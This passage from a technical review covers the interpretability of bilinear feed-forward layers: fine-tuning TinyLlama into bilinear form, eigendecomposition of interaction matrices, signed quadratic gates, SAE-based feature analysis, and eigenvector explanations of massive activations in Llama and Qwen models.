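Pearce and colleagues warn that bilinear tuning "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", where a circuit is a group of components that carry out some task together. An exact decomposition of a tuned layer describes the tuned model exactly, but it applies to the original TinyLlama only if the two models work alike. A similar loss doesn't establish that, because tuning could remove a rare fact, or replace one mechanism with another that does the same job, while barely changing the average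 loss.

The low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ doesn't make it safe to assume that the tuned model is close to the original either. Each step used 4,096 tokens, so training on 105 million tokens took about 25,600 steps. AdamW, the training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in one step. Most weights would move far less than this limit allows over the whole run, because the direction of their updates varies, but a weight pushed consistently in one direction could move by nearly 0.08. That is probably more than the size of most weights in a layer this wide.

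Testing this would require three models: the original, the bilinear version, and a copy that keeps its SiLU gates but is fine-tuned on the same tokens, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes circuits to some degree. The experimenter would pick a circuit already understood in the original, disable the same components in all three models, and compare how the outputs change. If the bilinear model differs from the original no more than the SiLU copy does, removing the curve has not itself changed that circuit.

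An analyst could test an individual layer by putting its tuned bilinear version into the original model, leaving the other 21 layers unchanged, and measuring the loss. If the loss barely rises, the tuned layer still does what the original layer did, and an explanation of one is a reasonable explanation of the other. If the loss rises a lot, the layers may have changed together, in which case the analyst couldn't apply findings from the tuned model to the original model one layer at a time.

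One can also compare the weights directly, without any text. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) is about tensor similarity as a way of comparing networks, and for bilinear layers a comparison of this kind is easy to write down. Let T be the tensor that the original layer's weights give with a linear gate, and let T′ be the tensor of the tuned layer. Their inner product, up to a constant that cancels later, is

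⟨T, T′⟩ = Σ_ab (d_a·d′_b) [(g_a·g′_b)(v_a·v′_b) + (g_a·v′_b)(v_a·g′_b)],

where a runs over the original neurons and b over the tuned ones. Dividing by the square root of ⟨T, T⟩⟨T′, T′⟩ gives a cosine between −1 and 1. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this cosine, and neither does exchanging a neuron's gate and up rows. For one TinyLlama layer the sum has about 32 million pairs, so nobody needs to build the full tensor.

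A cosine near 1 would mean that tuning repaired the model with small adjustments and left the interaction matrices close to those from the Taylor approximation. A low cosine would mean that the tuned layer's eigenvectors describe something tuning created, or at least something the linear gate didn't reveal in the original weights. But the cosine counts all input directions equally, including many that rarely occur in text, so it would be worth checking against the transplant.

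Distillation might also help. The tuned model would be trained to match the original's next-token probabilities instead of predicting FineWeb text. Training would then not reward learning the patterns of a new dataset, and the distance between the two models' predictions would measure the damage. Two models can make the same predictions by different means, so the tests above would still be needed, though distillation would make them easier to pass.

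### Larger models

A non-exhaustive search found no bilinear conversions of models larger than TinyLlama from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, including Pearce and colleagues' work on bilinear layers.

Compute doesn't seem to be the obstacle. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, fine-tuning an 8B model on 500 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or around 20 hours on one H100 at realistic speeds (though memory limits would require splitting the job over several). This assumes that a larger model needs no more tokens to recover than a smaller one. When Ge and colleagues changed the gates without retraining, the larger of their two models was hurt more, but that result measures the initial damage, not how quickly a model recovers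 from it.

### Bilinear models trained from scratch

Training a bilinear model from scratch avoids the question of how fine-tuning changed an earlier one. Pearce and colleagues compared three gates in a 6-layer transformer with roughly 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by larger language models. In the table, ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU as its gate function.

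| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 higher than the SwiGLU model's, and the SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the same loss. The difference vanished when both models trained for the same amount of time, because the bilinear model has no activation function to compute and so processes more data per hour. Pearce and colleagues note that this time advantage might disappear with more efficient code that computes SiLU in the same operation as the multiplication that follows it.

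Shazeer's T5 models showed a similar gap of 0.012 between bilinear and SwiGLU. The losses come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable, but both gaps are several times smaller than the 0.05 or 0.06 that remained after the TinyLlama conversions. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues wrote that tuning had brought TinyLlama to the loss expected of a pretrained bilinear model. The evidence is thin, since they had no bilinear TinyLlama trained from scratch to compare it with. The smaller gaps elsewhere suggest that the conversions stopped early, which fits with the loss still falling when they ended.

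Larger bilinear models also train well. Four models of about 500 million parameters, trained on FineWeb, covered each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with ordinary or bilinear attention. Bilinear attention replaces softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights, with the product of two sets of scores, which makes attention polynomial too. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference to how quickly the models reached a loss of 3.0. Models with bilinear attention did slightly worse, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data.

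That 4% is a rough figure. The models with bilinear attention had an advantage from about 10% more parameters, but they were trained with settings that an earlier project had tuned for softmax attention. At the size of GPT-2 Small the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the settings were especially well tuned for softmax at that size. The experimenter's estimate for the bilinear version ranged from 15% worse to 10% better. β annealing changes only the feed-forward layers, and for those layers alone the result is more favourable and agrees with the TinyStories comparison.

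### A gate that bends in both directions

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to recover the small loss in performance without giving up the eigenvectors. Their gate, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is curved. In the form they tested it is

SQS(z) = (z − 0.01·sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|),

where sgn(z) is 1 for zero and positive z and −1 for negative z. Apart from the tiny shift of 0.01, this is z divided by 1 + |z|/2. It gives 0.66 at z = 1 and 1.67 at z = 10, and it levels off at 2.

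SiLU passes large positive inputs and blocks large negative ones, whereas SQS shrinks an input by the same factor whether it is positive or negative. An SQS layer therefore gives the same output at x and −x, as a bilinear layer does. Each neuron's activation is roughly its bilinear activation, reduced by an amount that depends on the size of the gate input. Because of this dependence, the layer is not a fixed tensor. Eigenvectors computed from its weights ignore the shrinking, so they are only approximate, whereas a bilinear layer's are exact.

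On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Abohwo and Mosen found that the most important eigenvectors of SQS layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear layers. For the other eigenvectors, the similarity never fell below 0.5. SQS also learned these tasks better than the bilinear gate. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear gate reached a final test loss of 0.567 and an accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 0.389 and 86.2% for SQS and 0.361 and 86.8% for SwiGLU.

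Abohwo and Mosen's language results are much less informative. On TinyStories, the final losses were 1.9020 for SQS, 1.9042 for SwiGLU and 1.9065 for bilinear, a range of less than 0.005. This is little evidence of a gap between bilinear and SwiGLU that SQS could close. The image results are averages over five runs, but they don't report repeated runs for TinyStories. They also report three epochs of training in the text but 20 in the table of settings. The models had four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and the stories they produced were often ungrammatical. All the eigenvectors shown in the paper are from image models.

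### Studying bilinear models directly

Because of their warning about altered circuits, Pearce and colleagues concluded that it would be best to use and study the bilinear variant itself. One reason to do so is that bilinear and SwiGLU layers are similar, differing only in the curve of the gate. Both can use a single down column for two opposite features, since the product of the projections can be positive or negative. Findings about how one kind of layer stores information might therefore apply to the other.

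The similarity is limited, even between single neurons. When the gate input and the up projection are both strongly negative, a bilinear neuron responds as strongly as it would if both were positive, but a SwiGLU neuron hardly responds. A trained bilinear model can use this symmetry in mechanisms that no single SwiGLU neuron could implement.

A better argument for studying bilinear models is that interpretability researchers want methods that can explain a whole network, and these models are an easier place to try them because every interaction is explicit in the weights. A method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on Llama, and this holds even if the details of bilinear models don't carry over. So far, even bilinear models have been hard to explain. Researchers have not managed to fully explain one the size of GPT-2 Small that also has bilinear attention.

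One objection to training bilinear models from scratch is that companies don't deploy them. Someone who needs to know whether a particular Llama or Qwen model has learned something dangerous can't find out by studying a separately trained bilinear model, because its weights are different. Defenders of the approach reply that bilinear models could be useful in themselves, for example as specialised systems for jobs where reliability matters more than breadth, or as models of biological data that scientists want to learn from. An extra training cost of a few per cent would be acceptable for these uses. If the extra cost were nearer 50% at large scale, frontier developers would be unlikely to adopt bilinear models. The cost at that scale is still uncertain, because the largest comparison so far stops at 500 million parameters.

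## How does eigendecomposition explain a bilinear layer?

Eigendecomposition exactly rewrites a bilinear layer's output along one chosen direction as a weighted sum of squared linear functions of the input. This is useful to an analyst if a few terms make up most of the output and the input directions in those terms have a recognisable meaning. Both conditions hold fairly well in small image classifiers. The evidence for language models is less complete, and comes from models of up to 335 million parameters trained with bilinear layers from the start.

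### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, after a shorter workshop paper in June 2024. The procedure needs the layer's weights and an output direction:

1. Choose an output direction u.
2. Give each neuron a the weight u·d_a, which measures how far its down column points along u.
3. Add up the matrices g_a v_aᵀ with these weights, then average the sum with its own transpose. This gives the interaction matrix Q.
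4. Diagonalise Q. In other words, find perpendicular unit vectors e_i and numbers λ_i for which Qe_i = λ_i e_i.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by the size of λ_i, ignoring its sign.

The layer's output along u is then

u·y = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)².

For instance, the matrix [[1, ½], [½, 0]] from the earlier example with two neurons has eigenvalues 1.21 and −0.21, so its output x₁² + x₁x₂ splits into two squares:

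x₁² + x₁x₂ = 1.21(0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂)² − 0.21(0.38x₁ − 0.92x₂)².

At x = (1, 1), the two terms are 2.06 and −0.06, and they sum to the correct output of 2. For a layer as wide as those in Llama-3-8B, building and diagonalising one Q takes around 10¹² arithmetic operations, roughly as many as the model uses to process a hundred tokens.

The direction u can also be the difference between two output directions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that subtracting one symmetric matrix from another leaves a symmetric matrix, so an analyst can use the same eigendecomposition to study what makes the layer favour one output over another. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) builds the same Q for a chosen direction and calls it a task-specific interaction operator.

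### Why eigenvectors don't interact

Two features f_i and f_j interact along u only if f_iᵀQf_j is non-zero. For two different eigenvectors, e_iᵀQe_j equals λ_j(e_i·e_j), which is zero because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. Each eigenvector therefore contributes independently along u, so we can study the contributions one at a time. The same vectors generally interact along other output directions.

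Replacing e_i with −e_i doesn't change the output, because squaring removes the sign. Only the sign of λ_i determines whether an eigenvector raises or lowers the output. When an eigenvector is displayed as an image, with positive regions in blue and negative regions in red, an input that matches only the blue regions or only the red regions gives a large response. An input that matches both gives a small response, because the two parts cancel before squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

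### The best matrix and the best fit

Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest |λ_i| gives the rank-k matrix closest to Q, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. It need not give the closest output. If H is the part of Q that the analyst drops, and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the mean squared error in the output is

E[(xᵀHx)²] = 2‖H‖² + (tr H)²,

a formula that *CP-MLPs* uses to relate errors in coefficients to errors in outputs. Here ‖H‖² is the sum of H's squared eigenvalues and tr H is the sum of its eigenvalues. Suppose Q has eigenvalues −3, 2 and 2, and there is room for only one. Keeping −3 gives the closest matrix, but the dropped terms share a sign and their errors add up, for a mean squared error of 32. Keeping one of the 2s gives 27.

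Allowing a constant in the approximation removes the trace term and makes −3 the best choice again, with an error of 16 compared with 26 for the alternative. A constant is also natural in a transformer because, after RMSNorm, every x has the same length if G and V absorb the gains. Adding the same amount to all the eigenvalues then only adds a constant to the output, so their zero point is partly arbitrary.

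Real inputs cause a further problem because they vary much more along some directions than others. An eigenvector with λ = 10 contributes only 0.1 on average if e·x has a root mean square of 0.1, while one with λ = 1 contributes ten times as much if its root mean square is 1. In one figure of the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues ordered eigenvectors by their average contribution to the output instead of by eigenvalue, and the top one was often first or second by eigenvalue too. For zero-mean Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, diagonalising Σ^½QΣ^½ gives the best fit of a given rank, apart from a constant. But this requires input statistics, so it loses part of the appeal of working from weights alone.

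### The spectrum of one neuron

A single neuron has the interaction matrix S = ½(g vᵀ + v gᵀ), up to the factor u·d. S sends every vector into the plane spanned by g and v, so it has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. To find them, write ĝ and v̂ for g and v scaled to length 1, and c for ĝ·v̂. Then

S(ĝ + v̂) = ½|g||v|(c + 1)(ĝ + v̂)

S(ĝ − v̂) = ½|g||v|(c − 1)(ĝ − v̂).

The eigenvalues are therefore ½(g·v + |g||v|) and ½(g·v − |g||v|). Since |g·v| is less than |g||v| unless g and v are parallel, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. If g and v are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero. For example, if g and v have length 1 and are 60° apart, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron with random weights has two eigenvalues of almost equal size and opposite sign.

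A bilinear neuron is typically a difference of two squares. For example, the neuron x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Because a negative square appears whenever a neuron multiplies two different quantities, a spectrum with many negative eigenvalues is not evidence that the layer mainly suppresses the chosen output.

### How many neurons a matrix needs

*CP-MLPs* proves that the minimum number of bilinear neurons needed to form Q is the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative eigenvalues of Q, whichever is larger. For example, a rank-eight matrix with five positive and three negative eigenvalues needs only five neurons.

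Fewer neurons would not be enough. Each neuron can be written as one square minus another, so the sum of m neurons has m added squares and m subtracted ones. If Q had more than m positive eigenvalues, their eigenvectors would span a space with more than m dimensions, and some non-zero x in that space would make all m added squares zero. The neurons' total output at that x would be zero or less, but xᵀQx is positive there, so m neurons can't reproduce Q. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that Q can have at most m negative eigenvalues.

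To see why that many is enough, pair a positive term λ(q·x)² with a negative term −μ(p·x)². One neuron produces both, since

λ(q·x)² − μ(p·x)² = [(√λ q + √μ p)·x] [(√λ q − √μ p)·x].

Each unpaired eigenvector needs one neuron whose gate and up rows are equal or opposite. The paper tested the theorem by fitting quadratic functions of eight Gaussian inputs. The error fell to machine precision with the predicted number of neurons but stayed near the variance of the target with one fewer.

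A trained layer usually has far more neurons than are necessary for a single output direction. The bilinear transformer that Pearce and colleagues trained on TinyStories has 2,048 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Any Q therefore has at most 512 non-zero eigenvalues, so 512 neurons would always be enough, and about 256 would be enough if half the eigenvalues were positive and half negative. But the layer uses the same neurons for many output directions, and the theorem doesn't give the number needed for all of them at once.

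### Known input features and unknown output directions

An analyst who already has meaningful features for the layer's input doesn't need the eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues also express the tensor in terms of SAE features. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, used to measure how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder direction, used to add the feature to the reconstruction. If u is the encoder direction of an output feature, the interaction between input features b and c is f_bᵀQf_c, where f_b and f_c are their decoder directions. In the TinyStories model, there are about 2.1 million pairs of input features per output feature, counting each feature paired with itself. But the SAEs allow only 30 features to be active at a token, so at most 465 pairs contribute at that token.

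In a one-layer model, token embeddings can replace SAE features. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues looked for pairs of an earlier token and a current token that raise the score of a quotation mark, with the earlier token arriving through a particular attention head. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest interactions paired a speech verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or colon, so the rule the model had learned for opening quotations could be read from its weights.

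If the analyst has no output direction in mind, a singular value decomposition can supply some. Flattening the two input indices of the tensor gives a matrix with one row per output coordinate, and its SVD pairs each of a set of perpendicular output directions with its own interaction matrix, in order of size. Each interaction matrix then has eigenvectors as before. Nobody has to store the full tensor, because the output directions are the eigenvectors of DKDᵀ, where

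K_ab = ½[(g_a·g_b)(v_a·v_b) + (g_a·v_b)(v_a·g_b)].

In an MNIST classifier, the first direction Pearce and colleagues found separates digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. They judged the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits, but expected the approach to be more useful for models with more output classes.

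A layer's eigenvectors can also serve as output directions for the previous layer, which can then be decomposed in the same way. For a network made only of bilinear layers, repeating this step produces a tree that accounts for the whole computation. The workshop paper did this for a two-layer MNIST model, where most digits had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. The tree grows too quickly for large models, since a width of 300 already gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit. A transformer's attention layers would also interrupt this layer-by-layer decomposition.

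### Image classifiers

The MNIST models consist of a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout with a direction for each digit. When Pearce and colleagues kept only the 10 largest of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, counting positive and negative together, accuracy on held-out images fell by less than 1%.

Many of these eigenvectors are also easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. A negative one responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. Models trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

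Pearce and colleagues ran a stronger test on a task with a known answer. A public interpretability challenge had asked researchers to find the rule a classifier used to label MNIST images, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular 1 or its photographic negative. Their method doesn't apply to the original network, so they trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. Only one eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector matched the target image. The rule suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its opposite.

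The same researchers also used eigenvectors to build patterns that, when added to an image, make the model misclassify it as a chosen digit. These patterns lowered accuracy more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, which is evidence that the model relies on the directions the method finds.

Part of the low rank may come from the training settings. The MNIST models used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the small eigenvalues further. Adding input noise made the eigenvectors look cleaner, but its effect on rank is unclear. More noise led to fewer important eigenvectors according to the ICLR paper's main text, but to more according to an appendix. Abohwo and Mosen also found that the first few eigenvectors dominated the spectra of their SQS image models.

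### Negation in a story model

The best-known language example comes from the fourth layer of a 33-million-parameter bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues selected an output feature they call the not-good feature, which is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". A counterpart feature promotes negative words, and their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975.

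The interactions behind the not-good feature resemble a logical AND. Input features that promote negative words interact strongly with input features for negation, but neither kind has much effect by itself. When the story so far makes "bad" seem likely and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead.

Q has two outlying eigenvalues for this feature, 0.62 and −0.66. The output of those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation over all tokens, and 0.76 over tokens where the feature was active. By the pairing formula above, the two terms together make a single neuron:

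0.62(e₊·x)² − 0.66(e₋·x)² = [(0.79e₊ + 0.81e₋)·x] [(0.79e₊ − 0.81e₋)·x].

A product of two linear functions is a natural way to build an AND, since the output is large only if both factors are large. If one factor is zero for an input feature, that feature has no effect until another feature makes the factor non-zero. This is consistent with the weak effects of sentiment and negation on their own.

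Two eigenvectors out of 512 recover the main mechanism, but a correlation of 0.76 explains only 58% of the variance. Using all 512 would reproduce the active feature's strength exactly, apart from a possible constant, so the rest of the variation comes from the 510 discarded eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

### Larger language models

To see whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for many SAE features in three bilinear transformers. These were the TinyStories model and two models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb. They decomposed one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. Approximations using a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded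 0.75 for most features.

These correlations are far higher than an unstructured layer would give. If Q were a random symmetric matrix of width 512 and the inputs were standard Gaussian, keeping just the top two eigenvectors would give a correlation of about 0.12 with the full output. Real inputs are much less evenly spread, so random output directions in the same trained layer would be a fairer control, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

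The figures also cover only tokens where the feature is active. In the TinyStories model, 30 of 2,048 features are active at each token, so the average feature is inactive at about 98.5% of tokens. Correlations were generally lower on those inactive tokens, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. Measuring only active tokens is reasonable for studying what makes an active feature strong. But an analyst who wants to know what triggers a feature also needs to know how often two eigenvectors would predict it when it is absent, which the figures don't include.

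### Longer SAE training

The strength of these results depends on the SAE as well as the layer. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then approximated each SAE's features with two eigenvectors. In the table, loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

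| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The layer's weights were identical in all five cases, so a low correlation may come from poor output directions rather than from a complicated computation in the layer. Reconstruction error isn't a reliable way to detect poor directions, because it barely changed while the correlation more than tripled.

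Pearce and colleagues interpret the rise as a hidden transition near the end of training. In the SAEs with less training, features fell into a group with high correlations and a group with low ones, and longer training moved features into the high group. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that an undertrained encoder direction is the right direction plus random error. The error would add weak interactions from many neurons to Q, spread over hundreds of eigenvalues that a two-eigenvector approximation leaves out. The SAE could still reconstruct the output well because small errors in its many features partly cancel.

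On this account, longer training brings the SAE closer to directions that the layer computes simply, which is encouraging for the method. But the correlation was still rising when training stopped, and the experiment covers only one layer. The final mean correlation of 0.59 is also lower than the correlations for most features in the main experiment, which used SAEs with a quarter as many features relative to the layer's width. Larger SAEs may need more training to reach the same correlations, or their features may be harder to approximate.

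### What eigenvectors can miss

Eigendecomposition can explain a bilinear layer only if the analyst has meaningful output directions to apply it to. In a shallow model, these come from the readout. In the middle of a deep model, Pearce and colleagues get them from SAEs. SAEs are trained on a dataset, so the full analysis depends on data even though the decomposition uses only weights.

An eigenvector can also represent more than one concept. For the digit 1, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector whose positive and negative parts represent 1s with different slopes. In a one-layer model trained on stories, they decomposed the output direction for "swim" minus the average direction for nine other verbs. One eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, but the top positive one responded both to phrases like "love to" and to people putting on clothes, since "swim" can be the start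 of "swimsuit". They expect this mixing to be common in language, where only a few features are present at once, so unrelated ones can share an eigenvector and rarely interfere.

Some eigenvectors have to be interpreted together. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the effect on 4s, so interpreting the top eigenvector alone would be misleading.

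Because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, they can be misleading even when the computation is simple. Suppose the output is (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², where f₁ and f₂ are unit-length features with a cosine of 0.6. The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, neither of which is one of the features. Networks that represent more features than they have dimensions can't make them all perpendicular, so this problem is probably common in language models. Pearce and colleagues suggest decomposing the tensor with sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, which would not require perpendicular directions.

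In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) developed a related idea for a model's activations. Their autoencoder reconstructs the products x_i x_j from a sparse set of quadratic features. In one version, each feature is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared list, and the directions of these squares need not be perpendicular. They argue that methods based on rank miss much of the structure in neural representations, which typically use all the available dimensions. In Qwen 3.5, they show one feature that responds to years and another that is positive on "for instance" and "for example" but negative on other uses of "for".

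Dooms and colleagues found that autoencoders with different constraints on their quadratic features learned different features but recovered the same subspace of the input. If eigendecomposition behaves similarly, the space spanned by a layer's top few eigenvectors may be more trustworthy than any single eigenvector. However, the autoencoders decompose activations, so their features describe what a model represents rather than how a layer's weights compute it.

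## What does eigendecomposition show on Llama-class weights?

Eigendecomposition of Llama-class weights has shown how a few layers produce the extreme values called massive activations. In those cases, a single eigenvector predicts most of the layer's output. A limited search found no study that used the method to explain an ordinary feature, such as a topic or a grammatical role, in a pretrained SwiGLU model.

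### From pretrained weights to a testable prediction

The procedure for a pretrained layer adds two steps to the one for a bilinear layer, one at the start and one at the end:

1. Fold the RMSNorm gain into the weights. RMSNorm multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain γ_j, so multiply column j of both G and V by γ_j. The layer's input x is then the residual-stream vector rescaled to length √n, where n is the number of coordinates.
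2. Choose an output direction u. This can be a single coordinate, an SAE encoder direction, or the direction that raises the score of a word. (For a word, take its row of the output matrix and multiply it by the gains of the final RMSNorm.)
3. Replace SiLU(z) with z. Compute c = Dᵀu, which holds u·d_a for every neuron, and build Q = ½(GᵀCV + VᵀCG), where C is the diagonal matrix with c on its diagonal. (A gate of z/2 only halves Q.)
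4. Diagonalise Q.
5. Run real text through the model. At each token, compare the true output u·y with xᵀQx, and then with the part of xᵀQx that comes from the top few eigenvectors.

The comparisons in step 5 separate the error from the gate, which is the gap between u·y and xᵀQx, from the further error introduced by dropping eigenvectors. A bilinear layer has only the error from dropping eigenvectors.

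Skipping step 1 can give the wrong eigenvectors, because folding in the gains multiplies entry (i, j) of Q by γ_i γ_j. Suppose Q without the gains is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the gains are 0.1 and 1. The folded matrix has diagonal entries 0.02 and 1, so its leading eigenvector is orthogonal to that of the unfolded matrix. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Qwen weights, the eigenvectors computed without the gains were orthogonal to the direction that drove the layer.

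Llama 2 7B has n = 4,096 and 11,008 neurons per layer. Building one Q takes about 3.7 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, and a full diagonalisation adds roughly 5 × 10¹¹. Doing this for every output coordinate of all 32 layers would take about as much arithmetic as running the model on nine million tokens. An analyst who wants only the leading eigenvectors can avoid building Q, since

Qw = ½[Gᵀ(c ⊙ Vw) + Vᵀ(c ⊙ Gw)]

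for any vector w. One such product costs 3.6 × 10⁸ operations, so an iterative solver that needs a hundred of them is about 25 times cheaper than the full calculation.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a few eigenvectors will be enough. Each neuron adds a matrix of rank at most 2, so 2,048 neurons could give a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix full rank, and the layer has more than five times that many. If only a few eigenvalues are large, that is therefore an empirical finding about the trained weights. One way to judge whether an eigenvalue is large is to divide its magnitude by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In a random symmetric matrix of this width, this ratio is only about 3% for the largest eigenvalue.

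### The quadratic amplifier in Llama 2 7B

Sun and colleagues applied this analysis to the layers that create and cancel massive activations, taking one output coordinate at a time. They had checked that SiLU(z) ≈ z at the tokens concerned in Llama 2 7B. Output coordinate k is then

y_k ≈ Σ_a d_ak (g_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀU_k x, with U_k = Σ_a d_ak g_a v_aᵀ.

The symmetric part of U_k, written S_k, is the interaction matrix Q for u equal to coordinate k and a gate of z.

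They computed the Frobenius norm of U_k for every coordinate of every feed-forward layer, which requires no text. A few norms were far larger than the rest. These belonged to exactly the coordinates that carry massive activations ("massive coordinates"), and occurred only in the layer that writes the massive values and the layer that removes them. In Llama 3 8B, the norms that stand out also belong to the massive coordinates, which are 788, 1384 and 4062.

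The spectra are more informative than the norms, because a large norm could be spread over thousands of eigenvalues. For the massive coordinates of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue was orders of magnitude larger than all the others. Other coordinates had no such outlier.

This is probably because the down matrix has unusually large entries connecting certain neurons to the massive coordinates, and the gate and up rows of those neurons are nearly parallel. A neuron with exactly parallel rows has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so one such neuron with a very large down weight is enough to give Q a dominant eigenvector along its gate row.

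If λ is the dominant eigenvalue and s its unit eigenvector, then

y_k ≈ λ(s·x)² = λn cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between x and s. (The last line of the derivation in the paper has λ√n cos θ, which leaves out both squares.) Sun and colleagues call such a layer a directional quadratic amplifier. It amplifies inputs along one direction, and its output grows with the square of the alignment. For a random x, cos²θ averages 1/n and the output averages λ. A perfectly aligned x gives 4,096λ, and one with a cosine of 0.5 still gives 1,024λ.

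The eigenvectors also explain two regularities that researchers had already seen in the activations: massive coordinates rise together, and the ratios between their values hardly change from token to token. Sun and colleagues found that the massive coordinates have nearly the same leading eigenvector, so a token aligned with it makes all of them large at once. The ratio between two coordinates is then the ratio of their leading eigenvalues, which doesn't depend on the token.

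Q can't show which tokens will be aligned. Sun and colleagues had to follow the first token through the earlier attention layers to explain why it is usually aligned.

### Checking the eigenvector against the real layer

Sun and colleagues' argument depends on the gate being nearly linear. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the eigenvector with SiLU left in place. They studied vision-language models, which feed image patches as extra tokens to a pretrained text model. Some image tokens develop massive activations in the same coordinates as text tokens, usually at a later layer.

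Ngnawé and colleagues studied the layer that writes these values. They searched for the input direction that makes the real layer write as much as possible to a massive coordinate, with the sign seen in practice. They found it by gradient ascent, using the layer's weights and no images, then compared it with the leading eigenvector for that sign under a gate of z. The cosine between the two was at least 0.999 in all six text models they examined, five from the Qwen family and one from Mistral.

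The table also compares the sizes of the two. The prediction λn is calculated here from the published eigenvalues, and the last column is the real layer's output for an input along the eigenvector. Layers are counted from zero, and the Mistral values are negative in the model but shown without their sign.

| Text model and layer | Width n | Eigenvalue λ | Prediction λn | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
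| Qwen3-4B, layer 16 | 2,560 | 14.8 | 37,900 | 37,893 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 4,096 | 17.6 | 72,100 | 70,707 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 16 | 4,096 | 19.5 | 79,900 | 79,630 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 19 | 5,120 | 36.7 | 187,900 | 186,333 |
| Qwen3-32B, layer 43 | 5,120 | 71.7 | 367,100 | 365,735 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 38 | 5,120 | 16.7 | 85,500 | 85,273 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, layer 2 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 6,100 | 6,662 |

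For the Qwen models the prediction is within about 2%. The approximation for one coordinate requires open gates only in the few neurons that dominate that coordinate, and an input along s opens them. The approximation can therefore be accurate even though Mao and colleagues found that the gate vector as a whole is far from linear at the first token in two Qwen-based models.

Real tokens are only partly aligned with s, so the formula λn cos²θ is a harder test. Ngnawé and colleagues report the cosines of the affected image tokens for four models, and the sizes of the values written:

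| Vision-language model | Median cosine | Prediction λn cos²θ | Median value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 6,060 | 6,736 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.42 | 6,680 | 5,786 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.28 | 6,260 | 6,092 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.43 | 14,770 | 12,275 |

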